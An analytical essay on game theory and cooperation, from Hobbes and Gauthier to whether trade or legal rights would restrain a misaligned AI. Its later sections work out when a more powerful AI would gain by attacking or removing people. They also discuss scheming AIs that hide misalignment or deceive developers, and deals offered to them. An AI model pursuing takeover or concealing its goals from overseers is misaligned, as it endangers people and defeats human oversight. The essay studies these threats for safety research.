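A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 each time she cooperates with her own kind and loses 1/3 each time someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 each time he exploits someone. The constrained maximiser therefore does better on average when

*rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3 > 2*rq*/3, that is, when *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are exploited. For example, if they recognise each other in 90 per cent of their meetings, straightforward maximisers must exploit them in fewer than 30 per cent of the meetings between the two types. If only a tenth are constrained maximisers, the ratio of recognition to exploitation must exceed 11, and it must exceed 2 however common they are. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio must exceed 2.5 in an evenly divided population.

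Frank, Gilovich and Regan thought that, outside the laboratory, cooperators who could recognise one another would earn more than defectors. Gauthier's condition shows how reliable that recognition would have to be. It also shows that constrained maximisers fare worst when they are rare, as do the first reciprocators in a population of defectors.

### Whether the disposition is rational

The calculation treats other people's dispositions as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that it may apply only to one rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier lets agents respond to one another when they choose acts but not when they choose dispositions.

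Two constrained maximisers might also fail to cooperate even if each could see exactly what the other was like. If each will cooperate only if she expects the other to, both could wait indefinitely. Defining constrained maximisers as agents who cooperate with constrained maximisers doesn't help, because the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for something more basic, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second.

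A harder objection is that the disposition may stop being useful before the agent has to act on it. Suppose Claudia has kept her promise because she could see that Laura was a constrained maximiser. Laura's disposition has already secured Claudia's cooperation, so why shouldn't Laura drop it and take the 5 points? MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers two answers. The disposition might be a mechanism that Laura cannot switch off. She would then have had good reason to acquire it, but keeping her promise would be neither rational nor fully voluntary. Or she might have come to prefer cooperating with people like Claudia. Keeping her promise would then be rational, but it would no longer be a constraint on what she wants.

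MacIntosh thinks the second answer is right. But if Laura prefers to keep her promise, her payoffs have changed and she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier may have found a good reason for self-interested people to want to become less self-interested, but this doesn't show that cooperation is rational for someone who has stayed as selfish as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts like Gauthier's to revise the theory of rational choice have been less influential than answers to the Foole that rely on guilt or social penalties.

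### Danielson's programs

Programmers can make a program's disposition fully visible, which people cannot easily do with their own. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson built "moral robots" and had them compete with amoral ones. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) explains that the robots met in single encounters and could recognise each other's strategies. Danielson chose single encounters because he regarded cooperation for the sake of later rewards as mere selfishness, so a test of morality had to offer no future gain.

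One of Danielson's programs was a *conditional cooperator* based on Gauthier's constrained maximiser. He thought it was too generous, because it cooperated even with programs that would have cooperated whatever it did. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on its own. The table gives each program's score against the others, using the standard payoffs.

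| Program | v. unconditional cooperator | v. unconditional defector | v. conditional cooperator | v. reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No program scores more than the reciprocal cooperator against any opponent. Philipps compares it to a merchant who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain, whereas a conditional cooperator would charge everyone a fair price. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster", and Danielson used the phrase, with a question mark, as a chapter title.

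Danielson's defence was that kindness to unconditional cooperators indirectly helps defectors. In a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators, everyone scores 3. A defector scores 5 against unconditional cooperators and 1 against conditional ones, so defectors can spread once more than half the population cooperates unconditionally. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional ones. García and van Veelen later found that repeated-game reciprocity breaks down in much the same way, so Danielson had identified a real weakness. But his remedy may not be permanent, because conditional and reciprocal cooperators score the same once the unconditional cooperators have gone, and chance could then replace reciprocal cooperators with conditional ones.

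It is much less convincing as a moral defence. Philipps compares it to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Applied to people, the same reasoning would mean getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis had nobody to attack. The program protects cooperation in general by harming individuals who have done nothing wrong, and it gains by doing so. Philipps concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed.

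Players can resist exploitation without harming anyone. *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* describes simulations of a repeated dilemma that players can leave. Its "moral program" never defects, and leaves a partner who does. This avoids a common complaint about tit-for-tat, that it returns bad for bad. Danielson (2010), in *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, points out that tit-for-tat conflicts with the Sermon on the Mount, and that even Anatol Rapoport, who entered it in Axelrod's tournaments, had moral objections to it. But leaving works only for players who have a better alternative.

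Morality and self-interest diverge further in other games. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. If neither repairs it, both are ruined, but either can repair it alone at considerable cost. A selfish farmer should leave the work to a neighbour who is sure to do it, but do it himself if the neighbour is sure to refuse. The more stubborn farmer gets the better deal. In this game, known as Chicken, a selfish player does best by acting like a bully, who is tough with soft people and gives in to tough ones.

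### Norms as equilibria

Danielson hoped to find a rational form of cooperation in a single dilemma. An encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality* explains that Binmore and Skyrms expect less of ethics. They treat a moral norm as an equilibrium of a repeated or evolving game, so people have reason to follow it as long as enough others do. This avoids Gauthier's difficulty about rationality, but a repeated game has infinitely many equilibria, each a norm a society could have.

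Skyrms studied how one norm might become common, using a game in which two players each claim a share of a prize. If the claims add up to no more than the whole, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. The players could claim a third, a half or two thirds, and the replicator dynamics determined which claims spread. From most starting points, everyone ended up claiming half. Players who claim a third always get exactly that, while players who claim two thirds often get nothing.

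However, a population can also get stuck with half its members claiming a third and half claiming two thirds. The modest players always get a third, and the greedy ones get two thirds half the time, so both average a third. A newcomer who claims half succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter, so fair claims cannot spread. Everyone does worse than if they all claimed half, but nobody can do better by changing their claim alone.

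Fair players can take over if they meet one another often enough. In this mixture, they do better than the others if their extra chance of meeting their own kind, over random pairing, is above one in six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in simulations with an extra chance of one in five, every population ended up dividing the prize equally. It adds that explaining how fairness could evolve doesn't show that a particular person has reason to be fair, especially since the simulated players could not revise their claims.

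Binmore's theory makes more use of bargaining. A common rule for predicting bargains, proposed by Nash, selects the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement. If two people are dividing 10 points and would each get nothing without an agreement, each gets 5. If one of them would get 4 points without an agreement, that person gets 7 and the other 3. The result is efficient and both people gain, but the division favours whoever would do better without an agreement. A norm that began this way would partly reflect who was stronger when people settled on it.

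### Whether machines would evolve a conscience

In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), J. Storrs Hall argues that evolution could produce morality in machines as well as people. Hall compares moral codes to languages, since people inherit a capacity to learn a code and different societies teach different ones. A code spreads if obeying it, even against self-interest and common sense, makes a society larger, stronger or more widely imitated. Such codes can contain wisdom about long-term effects that their followers don't understand.

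On this view, artificial agents would eventually develop consciences too. Hall recommends building consciences into machines from the start rather than waiting, because most early societies of machines would waste their energy fighting one another and die out. Special rules protecting human beings would not be enough, since machines cleverer than their makers would find loopholes. But Hall thinks they would keep a sound general ethics, because they would understand why intelligent agents need one. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter from a later book by Hall, predicts that machines will become morally better than people.

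The evolutionary part of the argument depends on competition between societies. Efferson and colleagues found that such competition, combined with repeated dealings, can sustain cooperation, but the agents that evolved were generous mainly to their own group. Hall counts military power among the signs of a successful code and accepts that codes permitting slavery were viable. A society of machines could prosper under a similar code that subordinated people or weaker machines.

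In a later version of the argument, Hall says that agents do better the further ahead they plan. That is often true, and patience makes cooperation possible. But under the folk theorem, patience also makes lasting exploitation possible, so an agent that plans further ahead could settle on either.

### From cooperation to ethics

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues connect cooperation and morality most directly. In their theory of "morality as cooperation", moral rules are solutions to the various problems of living together. They identify seven kinds of moral behaviour: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. In 2019 they searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found 962 judgements of such behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. In *Morality as Cooperation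 Part II*, Hutchins (2024) extends the idea beyond human beings and argues that intelligent, self-interested agents in general must arrive at cooperative rules.

The survey is good evidence that people almost everywhere approve of these seven kinds of behaviour. It can't show that morality contains nothing else, because the researchers looked only for those seven. Moral foundations theory, a rival account associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, also includes care for those who suffer and concern for purity, neither of which is obviously a way of cooperating. A society's approval of loyalty or deference also doesn't settle whether they are good in a particular case, such as when loyal members of a raiding party cooperate.

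A morality based on mutual advantage has particular trouble protecting those who have nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. Hobbes says that people must treat one another as equals because those who think themselves equal will not make peace on any other terms. This argument does not protect anyone too weak to refuse unequal terms. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality. This is a serious gap, because most people would count cruelty to a helpless person among the clearest examples of wrongdoing.

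Partners can also cooperate at other people's expense, as pricing programs do when they keep prices high. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the example of two soldiers defending a mountain pass. Each would be safer running away, but if both run, the enemy will capture them both. A norm of standing firm solves their problem. Whether it is a good norm depends partly on what they are defending, which their payoffs don't include. In *Us and Them*, an article in the magazine Orbiter, a researcher describes studying the beginnings of cooperation by evolving programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and one of the programs developed what the article calls "a taste for genocide".

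Some stable norms harm the people who live under them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that almost any norm can last if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses honour killings of outsiders, which may deter insults where no strong institutions keep order, but can also set off cycles of revenge. Inequality can be just as stable. Suppose that when members of two groups play Skyrms's game with each other, those in one group by custom claim two thirds and those in the other claim a third. Someone in the poorer group who asks for half gets nothing, so nobody gains by breaking the custom alone.

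Finally, someone who behaves well only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does. Hobbes himself distinguished this from being just. In his terms, a person who avoids wrongdoing out of fear may be "guiltless" but is still unrighteous, because their will follows "the apparent benefit" and not justice. His reply to the Foole can make people guiltless, but it can't give them the nobility that he says real justice requires, which is "rarely found" and makes a person scorn to live by fraud or broken promises.

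### Reciprocity as a starting point

These objections count against the claim that morality is nothing more than cooperation, but they don't show that the two are unrelated. Philipps calls reciprocity one of morality's biological roots, although he thinks modern morality has outgrown it. Hobbes's chapter contains an example of the same development. He bases his laws on self-preservation, but sums them up as "Do not that to another, which thou wouldst not have done to thyself". Taken literally, that rule protects the weak as well as the strong. People can learn a rule because it is useful among equals and later see that it also applies to people who aren't their equals.

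Dispositions that people form in repeated dealings may also outlast the incentives that produced them. Gauthier expected societies to support cooperation by training people to feel guilty about cheating. If guilt over breaking her promise would lower Laura's payoff by more than 2 points, she will keep it even when nobody could punish her. Claudia can then trust her, and both do better, even if Claudia has no such feelings.

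An experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) gives this some support. Some people played repeated dilemmas that were likely to continue, and others played ones that were likely to end quickly. Everyone then played games only once, so generosity brought no return. Those who had been in the longer games were more generous. But the single games came straight after the repeated ones, so the experiment doesn't show how long the habit would last.

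Someone with a lasting habit of this kind passes up gains that a less scrupulous person would take. Evolution, or the training of an artificial agent, could therefore gradually eliminate the habit unless others can recognise it and prefer to deal with those who have it. This was Gauthier's condition, and it is easier to meet in a small community whose members know one another than in a large, anonymous one.

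## Whether repeated dealings would restrain an AI more powerful than people

Hobbes's reply to the Foole works best on someone who needs allies and cannot be sure of escaping punishment. Some writers on AI safety hope that a similar reply would work on a capable AI with goals of its own. They argue that even an AI that cared nothing for people would treat them well, because it would gain more from years of trade with them than from robbing or killing them.

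The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that what robots want matters less than whether they and people share a law both accept. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, people need not care much what it is. He compares people's position in the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than they are, to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property.

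Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI with wages and savings would risk losing them by revolting, whereas an AI with no legal standing risks nothing. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most developed version in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people and *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals people don't want them to have. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the police and courts would side with the developer. The AI can achieve its goals only by preventing this. Each side can either try to disable the other for good ("attack") or leave it alone ("ignore"). The table lists the AI's payoffs first.

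| | People ignore | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ignores** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the standard payoffs multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack. The payoffs are based on the assumptions that attacking is better than having to defend and that fighting destroys much of what they are fighting over.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be deleted might help, but people would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. Such a right also works only with some payoffs. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 points instead of 5,000, and people can share those 3,999 points with an AI that obeys them. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the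 AI to leaving it alone, so 3,999 points cannot satisfy both.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, each such exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides earn 3 points if they keep their word and 1 if they both cheat, but if only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns 0. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating earns 2 points instead of 5, so both sides keep their word and earn 3.

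No court could enforce a contract between people and an AI not to destroy each other, because a breach might destroy the courts too. But an attack would end all future trade. If each side earns 3 points per trade, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 points that a successful attack would have brought. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather trade.

### How much trade it takes

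Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic and ignore discounting, which they say would in general only increase the number of exchanges required. That is true only if the discount factor δ is high enough. Trade at 3 points a round is worth at most 3/(1 − δ) in total, however long it continues, so it can exceed 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at more than about 80 per cent of this year's.

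Their model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 points, whatever it has already earned. In reality, an AI that had traded peacefully for years could attack and keep its earnings. The prospect of future trade is what restrains it, so a long peaceful record is no protection in itself. Trade also makes both sides richer, which leaves more for an attacker to seize.

Even if future trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solution is a *stag hunt*, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both equilibria. They expect the larger gains from trade to favour peace. If trade is worth *V* points to each side, it is the better choice for a player who thinks the chance that the other will trade is above

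1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

When *V* is just above 5,000, each side must be about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and about 17 per cent at 10,000. To build this trust, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them at little risk. Giving up that advantage would be a costly signal that people intend to cooperate.

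They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This reasonably supports the general idea, but in these cases neither side was likely to stop needing the other altogether.

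### When one player can remove the other

The folk theorem relies on threats, and a partner must still be there to carry them out. With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 points, while permanent defection against grim trigger is worth only 14. Suppose an AI can remove its partner permanently in the round it defects, and can earn *x* points a round alone from then on. Removal is worth 5 + 9*x*, which exceeds 30 when *x* is above about 2.78.

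The AI would therefore gain by removing people even if it did slightly worse without them, because of the extra points it gets at once. For any δ, removal pays when

*x* > 5 − 2/δ.

If *x* is 1, this is the usual threshold for grim trigger. A more patient AI needs to earn more alone before removal becomes the better choice. The amount it needs is 2.98 points a round when δ is 0.99 and never rises above 3, so an AI that can earn more than 3 alone does better by removal than by equal cooperation, however patient it is.

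People could still offer the AI better terms, such as the unequal arrangement allowed by the folk theorem, in which the AI defects in every other round and they never do. With δ at 0.9, removing people would then be unprofitable as long as the AI could earn no more than about 3.8 per round alone. If it could earn more than 5, even letting it defect in every round would not be enough. Repeated dealings might therefore keep people alive without securing them fair treatment.

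### Weakness and usefulness

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak to resist or to make people feel the effects of their resentment. People would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but justice would not restrain how people treated them. The creatures could own things only with people's permission, and the relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other". *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures can still resent their position, even though they can't make anyone suffer for it.

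People would be the weaker party in dealings with a sufficiently powerful AI. They would then depend on the AI's compassion, if it had any, but the argument from trade was supposed to work without relying on compassion.

Hume thought that people had already treated both animals and one another this way. He writes that Europeans' superiority over the people they colonised "tempted us to imagine" the same relationship with them, and that Europeans then abandoned both justice and humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that a stronger party can do great harm by overestimating its advantage. Hume also says that men in many nations denied women all property, but that women could usually win a share of society's rights by charming individual men. A group with less physical strength may have other kinds of influence.

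Later in the section, Hume considers beings who could each survive and reproduce without help. They would have no use for justice either, even if equally strong. Weakness and self-sufficiency are therefore separate problems. In the example above, the AI gains by removing people only if they are too weak to stop it and it can manage nearly as well without them.

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) questions whether a large difference in power rules out trade. It responds to the common claim that an advanced AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of work that we would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or repairing small cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, paid in something like sugar. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

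Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could tell them that we would give them a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain. An AI could communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply. Grace concedes, however, that ants can do things we can't, while people may eventually have no such advantage over AI.

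The ant example is a good reply to the idea that power alone ends trade, but it doesn't show that trade would protect the weaker side. People get food and work from farm animals without bargaining with them. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires a sacrifice. An AI that found people useful would have a reason to keep them, but it might not have a reason to let them choose how they lived.

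### What could restrain a stronger AI

An AI that removed people would earn less alone, because it would lose their work and the **gains from trade** with them. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that it can pay to hire someone worse than you at a task if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could spend more computing time on primes.

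Repeated trade would restrain a more powerful AI only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of computer chips could offer people food and energy in trade. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Even when trade makes a society richer, those with the power to seize wealth may not bear the loss if seizing it reduces trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's own historical examples, the Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of wealthy merchants and used it to find more victims, although this stifled the country's commerce.

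If the AI might lose, the value of attacking depends on its chance of winning. Suppose a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, and δ is again 0.9. The table shows how likely the AI must be to win before attacking is worth more than equal cooperation.

| Points a round the AI could earn alone | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 51% |
| 10 | 32% |

An AI that could earn a lot on its own would therefore take large risks. One that expected to grow stronger might wait until its odds improved. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

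In another of their examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from fighting and would no longer accept half. A peaceful division would still be possible, but people would get at most 28 per cent.

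People and AIs could try to agree on how to divide resources before anyone knows which side will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes deals of this kind, mostly between people or countries. In one example, the United States and China agree to a fixed division of future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it. The same idea could apply to people and AIs, but the enforcement would have to withstand whichever side became stronger.

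Other AIs could punish an AI that harmed people, much as onlookers enforce cooperation in Binmore's three-player example. The AI would then still face punishment even if it removed its victim. Suppose that it could earn 4 points a round alone, but only 1 if the other AIs turned against it. With δ at 0.9, attacking people would no longer benefit the AI on average if the chance of the others turning against it was above about 41 per cent. In the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson hopes that robots will keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people.

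This assumes that there are several independent AIs and that they would treat an attack on people as an offence. They might instead apply one law to AIs and another to everyone else, as people apply different laws to humans and animals. Salib and Goldstein also think the first highly capable AI could plausibly be the only one that matters, since millions of copies with the same goals might act as a single player.

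Legal enforcement makes cheating in individual exchanges unprofitable and leads both sides to expect peace, but it assumes that neither side can overthrow the courts. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, this is a problem because, at first glance, a stronger AI would take people's property whenever the property, minus the cost of taking it, was worth more than anything people could produce with it. The post is somewhat more hopeful than its author's earlier view that the law would protect people only while AIs were about as weak as they are.

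Salib and Goldstein would add legal duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. They would not give AIs rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This system would reduce what a victorious AI could earn alone, while doing people less harm.

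These measures are meant to stop the AI from becoming too strong to restrain. But the rights themselves could make it stronger, because it could use its wealth to gain power. Salib and Goldstein accept that this might turn a conflict people could have won into a later one they would lose. They still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model an AI without rights is almost certain to attack. Their argument depends largely on that assumption. If many misaligned AIs would leave people alone even without rights, granting rights would prevent fewer attacks and the risk of empowering AIs would matter more.

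Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference if an AI could reliably defeat people while losing little, and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They write, "We are dead either way." They believe that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to meet these conditions, and could be far more capable than people without meeting them. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discussed whether companies could profitably build AIs with rights. A company that can't keep what its AI earns has less reason to build it.

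### Making deals while AIs are weak

Other researchers want to start with smaller bargains. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. People could offer such an AI a reward for admitting that it is misaligned and cooperating. One co-author writes in a summary that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept, while weaker ones might have no better option.

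People would have to give up the least in such a deal if the AI's wants were limited. An AI that could get nearly everything it wanted from a modest share of resources would gain little by risking a fight for the rest. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* considers the case for deals extremely strong because some scheming AIs may be like this.

There is still little evidence about what deals AIs would accept. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the offer of payment changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections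 to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that giving a model a way to object can reduce deception, but it is weak evidence that payment does.

In these deals people are the stronger party, so the AI has to decide whether to trust them. Axelrod's players could see the record of past moves, but an AI may not remember its earlier dealings, and Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a lot of control over the information it receives. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, so an AI could reasonably suspect that an offer was another test.

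Forethought proposes that companies adopt a policy setting out when they will be honest with AIs. According to Transformer, Lukas Finnveden and two collaborators propose marking genuine offers with a reliable "honest" tag and compensating AIs that people have deceived for safety tests. Later AIs could then judge people by this record, as long as they believed the record was real. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because they don't depend on anyone keeping a promise for years.

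Payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer gives the example of offering an AI $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed. The AI might scheme more and save the evidence to sell. Confessing may also be a bad deal for the AI, Salib told Transformer, because its developers could then modify it or refuse to release it. To make confession worthwhile, the developers would have to let the AI keep something it valued even after they learned that they couldn't trust it.
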